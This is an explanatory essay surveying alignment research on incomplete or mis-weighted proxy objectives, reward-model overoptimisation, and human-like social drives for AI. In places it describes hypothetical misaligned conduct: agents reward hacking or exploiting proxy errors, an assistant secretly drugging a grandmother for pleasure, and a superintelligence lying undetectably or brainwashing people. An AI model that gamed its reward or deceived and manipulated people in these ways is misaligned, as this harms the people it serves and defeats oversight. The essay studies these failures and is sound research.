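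Minimal Balance is easy to accept, but it implies only that the result will be imperfect. To show that people would be better off without the optimisation, Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If both are true, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

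Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that counts publications. The department may be better off publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance, maximising the count will ruin its research.

The conditions give different results in the two-feature world:

| Case | Worse off after maximising x? | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
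|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from (3, 3) | Yes | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Starting from (2, 2) | No | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Starting from (3, 3), utility between 0 and 1 | Yes | Fails | Holds | Holds |

Actual Balance gives the right answer in all three cases, but it is not a necessary condition for harm. Suppose an objective omits both the grandmother's phone calls and her visits from friends. She could lose either one and be no worse off than today if she had more of the other. But maximising the proxy would eliminate both, leaving her worse off. A weaker condition would cover this case, namely that every state with *all* the omitted features at their minimum is worse than the present one.

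Neth also measures the utility lost when an objective is incomplete. The ideal proxy loss is the difference in utility between the best possible state and the one the agent reaches, which is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, in the original example. Discovering and maximising the true utility would be worthwhile if doing so would reduce utility by less than this. The actual proxy loss is the utility of the present state minus that of the agent's final state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

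The Actual Balance condition very probably holds if an objective omits consciousness, but it could fail if the objective omits only humour, because a world without jokes or disease might be better than this one. People who call value fragile therefore need to show that an AI's objective would omit something as essential as consciousness.

### Agents that still care a little about what the score omits

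The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives omitted features no weight, but a partly aligned system might give them some. Wang and Huang (2026) model this case in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They build on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers neglect tasks their employers find hard to measure. In Wang and Huang's model, a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, rather than the values the agent has absorbed, drives its behaviour. Suppose people give a quality a weight of w. If nobody evaluates that quality, the agent gives it a weight of (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation rewards it with weight r, the agent gives it λr + (1 − λ)w.

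Suppose the household assistant divides its effort between the family's health, which earns a score, and their privacy, which doesn't. Both matter equally to the family, the score weights health correctly, and the benefit of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50:50. With λ at 0.5, the assistant spends 80% of its effort on health and 20% on privacy, and the family gets 95% of the best possible total benefit. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99:1 and the family gets 77%.

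Wang and Huang prove that under their assumptions the agent will put too little effort into the omitted qualities, but the example shows that this shortfall can be nearly harmless. Even modest concern for privacy prevents most of the loss here, though this depends on the family's benefits from health and privacy adding up. If they multiplied instead, the same two splits would preserve only 80% and 20% of the best possible value.

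Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations will omit more as agents gain tools, because developers have to check combinations of tools as well as each tool separately. If every pair matters, ten tools require 55 checks (10 tools and 45 pairs), while 100 tools require 5,050. A developer who has time for five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks for ten tools but only 10% for 100. This may exaggerate the problem, since one good overall score can depend on many qualities at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score discards most of the information. But the true utility is also a single number, so the important question is which features a score depends on.

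### Holding everything else constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first still rewards only some features, but makes the agent refer to the full state of the world and keep every omitted feature unchanged. The proxy then equals the true utility with the omitted features fixed at their starting values, so any increase in the proxy also increases the true utility. In Neth's world, an agent that starts at (2, 2) and must keep beauty at 2 can raise happiness to 4. This raises the true utility from 4 to 6, whereas maximising happiness without the restriction raises it only to 4.25.

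This remedy requires little human supervision once the agent is running, but a lot of preparation. Someone has to give the agent a way to detect and preserve everything people care about, including things nobody has thought to list. They also have to know how the features in the proxy trade off against each other.

Preserving everything may not be desirable. One of the NeurIPS referees imagined a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The agent would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. An assistant that must hold the grandmother's social life constant would have to stop her from making a new friend. The remedy works best in environments where little changes without the agent's action.

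### Updating the proxy

The second remedy relies on continuing human oversight. At regular intervals, a person reviews what the agent has done and then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the agent off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately, because between two inspections it could destroy an enormous amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy.

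Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted features only when this helps to raise the proxy. The person should then choose the features with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in a feature divided by the extra cost:

$$\text{sensitivity of feature } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

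At (4, 2) in Neth's world, a little more happiness takes four times as many resources as a little more beauty, and the two are equally valuable. Beauty therefore has four times the sensitivity, so it should be the proxy. If the agent raises beauty from 2 to 2.5, happiness falls only from 4 to about 3.84, and the true utility rises from 6 to 6.34. But the person has to intervene before the agent goes much past (3.32, 3.32), or the agent will continue until no happiness is left.

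So the overseer has to know what matters most at each stage, inspect the world often enough and be able to change the agent's objective. The agent must also work slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their decisions. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that calculating the sensitivities requires knowing the true utility, and designers who knew that could use it as the objective. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value.

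The objection is strong against the exact procedure but weaker against the general idea. A parent who cannot write down the family's utility function may still notice that the grandmother has become lonely and tell the assistant to arrange more visits.

Either remedy can improve on the starting point, but neither guarantees the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining them does. At each stage, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the agent holds everything else constant. The agent keeps trading what people care about least for what they care about most, until no such trade is left. This guarantee requires compactness, a utility function with no increasing returns, a similarly well-behaved cost function, and the demanding assumptions behind both remedies.

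Neth considers a more modest strategy called "chill optimization". People let the agent maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to judge whether life is improving overall, but not how much each feature matters. Even the overall judgment can be difficult, because harm may appear years later or have some other cause. The strategy also requires an agent that lets people switch it off, though Neth thinks ensuring this is arguably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.

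## When every value is included but weighed or learned slightly wrong

An overseer who kept adding features to a proxy might eventually include everything people care about, but the agent could still misjudge a few situations or give the right values the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues ask how accurate the agent's values would have to be before people could safely let it optimise without limit. In their model, developers train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then release it and never correct it. Cross and colleagues consider three such tests and find that each can let through an agent that would ruin the world.

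### Optimisers and catastrophes

Let f(x) be the value people place on a state of the world x, and g(x) the value the agent places on it. Before the agent acts, every state has some probability. The agent, an optimiser of strength k, then shifts probability towards states where g is high. At k = 0 it changes nothing. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and as k grows without limit, almost all the probability collects on states where g is close to its maximum.

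The Boltzmann optimiser is one example. If a state's starting probability is p(x), its probability at strength k is

$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

When the starting probabilities are equal, this has the same form as the model of the father's choice between pastry and fruit, with k in place of β.

Cross and colleagues call g "η-catastrophic" if expected human value ends up at or below some level η as k increases without limit, for any starting probabilities and any optimiser the agent uses. They call g "catastrophic" if human value falls to the lowest level of any state.

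The definition is strict in requiring every optimiser to lead to the bad result. But η can be any level below the best attainable, so an η-catastrophic outcome may be pleasant. If the best state is worth 0.9, an agent that always ends in a state worth 0.8 is 0.8-catastrophic. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the word in a more ordinary sense. It compares the result with what people would have if nobody deployed the agent, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second is typically far worse than the first, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, and a catastrophe in this sense undoes that work.

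### A railway junction

Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. People rate sending both trains straight on at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent's ratings are the same except that it rates the crash at 1.

Suppose all four settings start out equally likely and the agent is a Boltzmann optimiser. At strength 10, the settings have weights of e<sup>9</sup> ≈ 8,103, e<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1,097, e<sup>4</sup> ≈ 55 and, for the crash, e<sup>10</sup> ≈ 22,026. These add up to about 31,281, so expected human value is

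$$\frac{0.9 \times 8{,}103 + 0.7 \times 1{,}097 + 0.4 \times 55}{31{,}281} \approx 0.26$$

The table compares this agent with one whose ratings are all correct.

| Strength | Chance of a crash | Human value, one wrong rating | Human value, correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

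Here the wrong rating does harm from the start, because crashes start out common. If a crash has a starting probability of only one in 1,000 and the other settings are equally likely, expected human value under the same agent first rises, from 0.67 at strength 0 to 0.88 at strength 20, then drops to 0.62 at strength 50 and 0.01 at strength 100. Someone who tested the agent only up to strength 20 would see no sign of the problem.

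Making the crash rarer delays the fall, but not by much. A crash that starts with a probability of one in 1,000 becomes more likely than the best setting at a strength of about 58. One that starts at one in a million, a thousand times rarer, does so at about 127, only about twice the strength. Nobody knows how these strengths correspond to the abilities of a real system.

The general result concerns a world with a finite number of states, N, and a test that limits the share of states on which the agent may disagree with people. If people rate no state as perfect (a value of 1) and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic agent can pass the test whenever the permitted share is at least 1/N. A smaller share rules out disagreement on even one state, so the test is safe only if it requires complete agreement. At the junction, the threshold is one in four. For a network with 20 switches,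 which has 2<sup>20</sup> settings, it is about one in a million.

The test can be more lenient if people rate some states as perfect. Suppose they gave 1 to both trains going straight on. The agent could then rate the crash as highly as that state but no higher, and some optimisers would break the tie in people's favour. To guarantee a crash, the agent would also have to underrate the perfect state, which makes two wrong ratings out of four. In general, if people use at least three different ratings, the threshold is the number of perfect states plus one, divided by N. This higher threshold offers only limited reassurance, because an agent that is indifferent between a perfect journey and a crash does not count as catastrophic.

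### Thin spikes

Cross and colleagues' second test applies to states that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Most of the world is like this, rather than divided into a few settings. Testers sample states at random, and the agent passes if its ratings are within a set tolerance in all but a small share of cases. A catastrophic agent can pass however small the tolerance and the allowed share of errors are.

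The proof constructs one. Suppose the household assistant can set the heating anywhere from 10 to 40 degrees, and the family rates 20 degrees at 1 and 40 degrees at 0. The assistant's ratings follow the family's almost everywhere, but within a hundredth of a degree of 40 they shoot up to 1. It also rates temperatures around 20 degrees slightly too low, by less than the test tolerates, so it rates 40 degrees highest. The full proof adds a second spike, pointing down, so that the ratings still run from 0 to 1. A tester who picks temperatures at random has a one in 3,000 chance of hitting the upward spike, and 3,000 tests would miss it about 37% of the time. If the developer tests more, a thinner spike will still pass. A strong enough optimiser will still find the spike and set the heating to 40 degrees.

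This test limits how often the agent is wrong, but not how wrong it can be. If the assistant's ratings were off by at most 0.05 at every temperature, its favourite would be worth at least 0.9 to the family, since it could overrate a bad temperature by at most 0.05 and underrate the best one by at most 0.05. But random sampling cannot establish that the ratings are accurate at every temperature. Testers could rule out this particular spike by checking 40 degrees directly, but as Cross and colleagues point out, an agent that is right about the worst state can still favour one that is almost as bad.

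One could object that no sensible training process would produce such a spike, and Cross and colleagues call their own construction "not particularly natural". If a system's ratings can change only gradually, a spike must have some width, so testers will soon find it in a world with one dimension. They are less likely to find it in a world with many dimensions, because a region that covers a fifth of the range in each of 20 dimensions takes up only about one part in 10<sup>14</sup> of the whole.

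### The right values in the wrong proportions

Only tradeoff proxies pass the third test. Their ratings rise whenever one valued feature increases and the rest stay the same. An agent guided by such a proxy moves towards the frontier, the set of states where one feature can't increase without another decreasing.

An agent that values every feature but weighs them wrongly might still choose a part of the frontier that people dislike. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the possible amounts of each feature are limited, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. The proof shows that for each point on the frontier, some weighing of the features makes it the agent's one favourite. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate figures for both. Some tradeoff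 proxies would have it buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers. It would do the same if its objective left out satisfaction altogether.

How much people lose depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value two features, a and b, at 2a + b, while the agent values them at a + 2b, and neither feature can be negative.

| Frontier | Agent's choice | Value to people | Best possible | Share achieved |
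|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| a² + b² = 1 | a ≈ 0.45, b ≈ 0.89 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 80% |

On the straight frontier, the agent gains a whole unit of b for each unit of a it gives up, so it goes all the way to one end. On the quarter circle, each further unit of a it gives up yields less b than the last, so it stops while some a is left. The straight frontier can also produce a complete catastrophe. If a household must spend its entire budget on a and b, the choice that yields half the attainable value is also the worst one available.

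These weights are more than slightly wrong, since the agent gives twice the right weight to b and half the right weight to a. Additive values are fairly robust to small errors. Suppose the total value is a weighted sum of features that cannot be negative, and each of the agent's weights is within 10% of the right one. The agent then achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the best possible value, regardless of the number of features or the shape of the frontier. If the weights are within 1%, it achieves at least 98%. This supports Grace's suspicion that giving a little too much weight to satisfaction compared with joy would not be a disaster.

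The guarantee fails if the agent combines the features in the wrong way. Suppose people value the product of a and b, because either is worthless without the other, and the agent values 1.01a + b. On the straight frontier, people would want half of each, but the agent chooses a = 1 and b = 0, which is worth nothing to them. An agent can therefore give every value nearly equal weight, as people would wish, and still produce a worthless outcome because it doesn't account for their need for a balance.

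### From possible to likely

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. They don't estimate how often training would produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, someone would have to specify how likely training is to produce each possible set of values.

Even the railway junction example is much less alarming with such probabilities included. Suppose training always replaces one of the four ratings, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1. A perfect optimiser then causes a crash only if the replaced rating is the one for the crash (a 25% chance) and the new number is above 0.9 (a 10% chance), so the risk is 2.5%. On average, people get 0.825 out of a possible 0.9. An agent that passes the test can still be catastrophic, but it will usually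 be a good one.

The reassurance does not carry over to a large network. With 20 switches, there are about a million settings. If one rating in 1,000 is wrong in the same random way, about 1,000 ratings would be wrong, about 100 of them above 0.9. If 0.9 is the best correct rating, the setting the agent rates highest is almost certain to be one it has misjudged. Because the errors are random, the agent is in effect choosing a setting at random, which may be much better than choosing the worst one but is still a poor way to run the trains.

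Real training errors are not random like this. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favours simple functions. There is some evidence for this, but they note that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions. Suppose each extra bit in a function's description halves its probability. If a harmless set of values takes 100 bits to describe and a harmful one takes 120, the harmful one is about a million times less likely. In another language, the harmless set might still take 100 bits but the harmful one only 90, making the harmful one about 1,000 times more likely. To tell which is more likely, researchers would need to know which kinds of simplicity a particular training process favours.

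In their work on consequentialist objectives, Marklund and colleagues do include probabilities. They treat both the true value of each outcome and the environment as random, and calculate how much information designers must supply to keep a very capable agent above a safety threshold V. The required number of bits is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

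Here ε is the average result of pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, designers need at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical photo file.

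Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a power grid's software, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs, and they suggest that describing one might take terabytes. Designers might need millions or billions of these descriptions, because most of the outcomes described would turn out to be unattainable. These figures are guesses, and the formula doesn't allow for generalising between outcomes. The calculation helps clarify which quantities matter, but nobody has measured them.

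### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers can at least measure what happens when a real system optimises a learned proxy. In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. They called this model's scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

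They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a statistic for how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

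$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Both curves rise at first and later fall. The coefficient α describes the early gains and β how quickly they erode. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 (choosing from about 1,400 answers) with a gain of 1.25, and the gain is gone by d = 5 (about 200 billion answers). Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

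Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Developers commonly use a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour, but here it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on the settings they used.

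Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised the proxy by about the same amount, which is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to exploit it more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other work in which more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one, so one experiment with two model sizes offers little reassurance that capability doesn't worsen the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the rise and fall also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too.

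Fresh feedback helps because a new proxy can correct errors the model has begun to exploit. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into r rounds, each with a new proxy, adds βd ln r to the final reward. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing gains.

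These experiments measure the average quality of answers, not the chance that a powerful agent will find something like the railway crash. The gold model is a substitute for people, so the experiments also leave out any difference between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

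### Heavy-tailed errors

An imperfect score doesn't always make things worse. If true quality and the score's errors are independent and normally distributed, higher-scoring answers are always better on average. When the two vary equally, for example, half of any improvement in the score is, on average, an improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that the decline they observed must have another cause, and attributed it mostly to the proxy scoring unfamiliar answers poorly.

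*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that much depends on the most extreme errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential function as that value grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but human height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

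Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and someone picks the highest-scoring of many answers. The table gives the average quality of the answer they pick, in standard deviations above the mean. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for x above 1.

| Number of answers | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
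|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

A longer search finds a better answer if the errors in the machine's values are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, it finds an answer with a larger error that is barely better than one picked at random.

A KL penalty may not prevent this. If errors follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, the original model gives an answer with an error above 1,000 about once in a million times. Training it to do so once in 1,000 times raises its average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. Using errors above a million, it could gain the same amount with a divergence of about 0.00001. The model would hardly seem changed, and its answers would be no better on average. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score this way with an arbitrarily small divergence.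 If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead raises true quality without limit.

"Catastrophic" is much milder here than it is for Cross and colleagues. It means that the optimised model is no more useful than the original, not that it brings about the worst possible world. Kwa and colleagues also don't claim that training will usually end this way, since other high-scoring models exist and the result depends on how training proceeds. They recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent it.

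Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score, but what they found scored too low and was too improbable to be worth exploiting. This is reassuring about those two models, but real errors are probably not independent of quality. Heavy-tailed quantities are also common enough elsewhere that they expect some future rewards may be heavy-tailed. A reward based on profit seems more likely to be heavy-tailed than one based on raters' opinions of a paragraph.

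### How much more feedback helps

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the achievable reward depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, they prove in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

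where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. If K is 5, the gain cannot exceed about 3.2 standard deviations, however much feedback there is. If K is large and p is 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. So 500 times as much feedback raises the limit by only about 37%. They conclude that developers should increase K in step with the logarithm of the amount of feedback. If K grows faster than that, they risk overoptimisation.

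Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the predicted curve accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the best gold reward. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the curve still accounted for about 95%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that extra feedback brings rapidly diminishing returns.

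Their results describe the peak of each curve, which they located using the gold reward. A developer has no gold reward and has to decide when to stop without knowing exactly where the peak is. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judgements or by retraining a language model. Their theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and they leave other distributions to future work.

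## Whether a human-like mind would close the gap

If extra feedback brings rapidly diminishing returns, developers could try a different approach. Instead of correcting a machine's values from outside, they could build a mind that comes to care about things in the way people do. But "human-like" can mean several things. Suppose the family wants an assistant that resembles the grandmother's nurse:

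- It could imitate her choices, doing whatever a typical nurse does in each situation. It would then pick up bad habits as well as good ones, such as cutting corners at the end of a shift, and it would have nothing to imitate in a situation no nurse has faced.
- It could have her social drives, so that the grandmother's distress bothers it and her gratitude pleases it. But the nurse's drives turned into kindness while she grew up in a human body and a human culture, and they might turn into something else in a machine.
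- It could reason about values as she does, extending what she already believes to unfamiliar cases. If it started from different beliefs, it could use her method and still disagree with her.

Current language models come closest to a mind that imitates people. According to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, imitative learning was still the main source of their capabilities in July 2026. He proposes copying human drives instead.

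### Byrnes's social drives

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that someone has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built a machine that learns the same way. The machine is already powerful and pursues its reward with no concern for people. Other groups will probably build their own within a year or two. Its builders ask Byrnes what reward function to write, which he considers by far the most important decision in making such a machine safe.

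He looks to the brain for an answer. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his picture of it as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem picks up almost everything from experience, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that shape what it learns. Byrnes thinks that compassion and pride grow out of a few of these innate rewards, and he concentrates on four:

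| | How the other person feels | How the other person feels about me |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good | Approval Reward: their liking me feels good |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: their annoyance with me feels good |

He would leave out the bottom row, perhaps by fixing a single setting so that the machine regards everyone as a friend.

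Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. A powerful machine that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap them all to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. He explains in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that it fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. The nurse sees that the grandmother is pleased with her, and this feels good. Later she only has to imagine the approval of people she admires, and eventually she takes pride in being considerate even when nobody is watching, which keeps her from drugging people against their will.

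### From a drive to a reward function

Nobody can define the grandmother's sadness in a few lines of code, so the machine has to learn the concept before a reward can depend on it. Byrnes sketches how this might work:

1. The machine watches a great deal of video and forms concepts of human emotions, because these help it predict what people will do. Programmers find the concepts inside the machine and label them.
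2. Detectors for faces and speech tell the machine when it is dealing with a person. A small reward for paying attention to people keeps it thinking about what they feel.
3. The reward function responds to those thoughts. Video is enough for sympathy, but approval requires live people who react to the machine. Developers can choose whose approval counts, which the parents of teenagers cannot.

If the programmers keep correcting the machine with new labelled examples, it will eventually reach situations, such as those created by a new technology, where the labels no longer capture what the programmers meant. If they stop, the machine will go on learning, and its concepts will drift away from the old labels. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but he notes that human societies face the same problem, and he leans towards continuing to correct the machine.

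Byrnes also has to influence which virtues the machine takes pride in. If it wants a person's approval, and that person sometimes approves of honest answers and sometimes of flattering ones, the machine may learn to seem honest. Byrnes would rather start from a dislike of being confused, which he thinks can grow into pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He believes his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that would tell people what it thinks about the dangers of AI whether they liked it or not. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is his favourite because the others he can think of seem worse.

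### The failures Byrnes expects

A machine might misjudge who counts as a person. People care about some animals and not others, and they can stop caring about other people altogether. A machine might likewise be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, or it might spend resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears.

Good behaviour may also depend on the risk of getting caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover. If it simply craved admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. But Byrnes points out that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. He concludes that some pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but not automatically.

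He also worries that the desire for pleasure might gradually overcome the virtues. A machine that respected social norms might slowly shift them until people accepted the heroin drips. Byrnes replies that a machine with foresight could notice this and object. He also argues that some strength of sympathy must be right, since sympathy has no effect at zero and overrides everything else when it is very strong.

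The right strength of sympathy may be hard to find. Suppose the assistant can arrange a visit that gives the grandmother 5 units of pleasure and takes 1 unit of effort, or secretly drug her, which gives her 100 units but loses the assistant 30 units of pride. It multiplies her pleasure by a sympathy weight w and subtracts its own effort or lost pride. If w is below 0.2, it does nothing. Between 0.2 and about 0.31 it arranges the visit, and above that it drugs her. If someone then invents a drug that gives her 1,000 units for the same loss of pride, the assistant will use it at any weight above about 0.03 and do nothing below that, so no weight makes it arrange the visit. In this example, lost pride is a fixed amount that enough pleasure can outweigh. An assistant that refused to drug people however much pleasure it gave them would be safer, and closer to the kind of motive Byrnes hopes for.

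### How human-like is sufficiently human-like?

Byrnes thinks the approach could work because, if people can do things that lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. If people can't, he argues, the future will go badly whatever anyone builds.

This argument shows at most that success is possible. Con men have human minds too, and Byrnes says that some people are helping with the problem of AI while others are making it worse. He therefore wants a detailed theory, not yet developed, of how innate drives of different strengths produce adults with different motives.

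The word "sufficiently" could also make the claim empty. If it means "similar enough to do whatever good people would do", the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone build the machine. To be useful, the claim has to specify how the machine must resemble people. Overall similarity is a poor guide to this, because the effect of removing a single human drive depends on which drive it is. A mind without Approval Reward may drug everyone to keep them happy, and one without Sympathy Reward may want people's admiration but not care about their happiness, while a mind that lacks only spite may be better than most people.

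Even leaving out spite could weaken a machine's sympathy for people. Byrnes thinks a machine without spite would still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough. But he also thinks sympathy works partly by briefly simulating what another person feels, and a machine that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly. He suggests that developers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find some other way to prevent this.

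### An even deeper atheism

Suppose the builders overcome all this and produce a mind that differs from the nurse's no more than her neighbour's does. Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* whether that would be close enough. The argument that value is fragile isn't specific to machines, and people's values also differ slightly from one another's.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as one blissful experience repeated forever. If they would still accept such futures after careful reflection, then from Yudkowsky's point of view they are in effect paperclip maximisers.

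People may not notice such differences because they mostly agree about familiar cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. Beyond West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. Both would give a score of +10 to curing a disease that causes 10 units of suffering. But they would disagree about a civilisation with a million units of happiness and 10 of suffering, which the classical utilitarian would score at 999,990 and the negative utilitarian at −10. Both would score an empty universe at 0, so with unlimited power the classical utilitarian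 would fill the universe with such civilisations and the negative utilitarian would empty it.

The reasoning also applies to one's own future self, since reading a book or falling in love may slightly change a person's values. Someone who took fragility seriously enough would have to conclude that only the person they are at this moment can safely run the universe. This is the "deeper atheism" of the title, a lack of faith in every mind but one's own. Carlsmith doesn't accept it, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He argues that anyone who distrusts all AIs on grounds of fragility needs to explain why they shouldn't distrust nearly everyone on the same grounds.

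### Convergence, tolerance and shared power

One explanation would be that people's values converge when they reflect. The classical and negative utilitarians, for example, might agree if they talked for long enough. People share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If people converge because they find the same arguments persuasive, a machine that could follow those arguments might converge with them. The case for copying humans' innate drives would be stronger if people converge because they share those drives.

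Perhaps value is less fragile than the argument assumes. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. If so, some differences in values are tolerable, and researchers can ask which ones. One possible reason is that limited resources can satisfy people's selfish wishes. A man who wants comfort for his family needs only a tiny part of a galaxy, which leaves the rest for his more generous aims. But if that is the reason, developers could try to give AIs wishes that are just as easy to satisfy, and those wishes wouldn't need to be human.

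Carlsmith puts more emphasis on power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections stop any one of them from imposing their values on everyone else. On this view, much of the danger seems to come from assuming that a single agent has total control, and any such agent would be frightening. He warns that this is only partly comforting, because AI might destroy the existing balance of power. Dividing power among many AIs also does people little good if none of those AIs cares about them. Those with good values need enough power to protect themselves, but they don't need total control.

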